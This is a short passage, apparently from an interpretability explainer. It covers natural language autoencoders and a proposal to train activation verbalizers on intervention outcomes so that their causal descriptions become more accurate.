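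A natural language autoencoder is less prone to this failure because the reconstructor receives only the words. The words therefore have to carry information about the activation, even if some of the claims are false. To make the claims more accurate, training would have to reward true statements about causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training verbalizers to predict, among other things, the results of interventions. Such training would penalize a verbalizer for describing Texas as unused if replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento.
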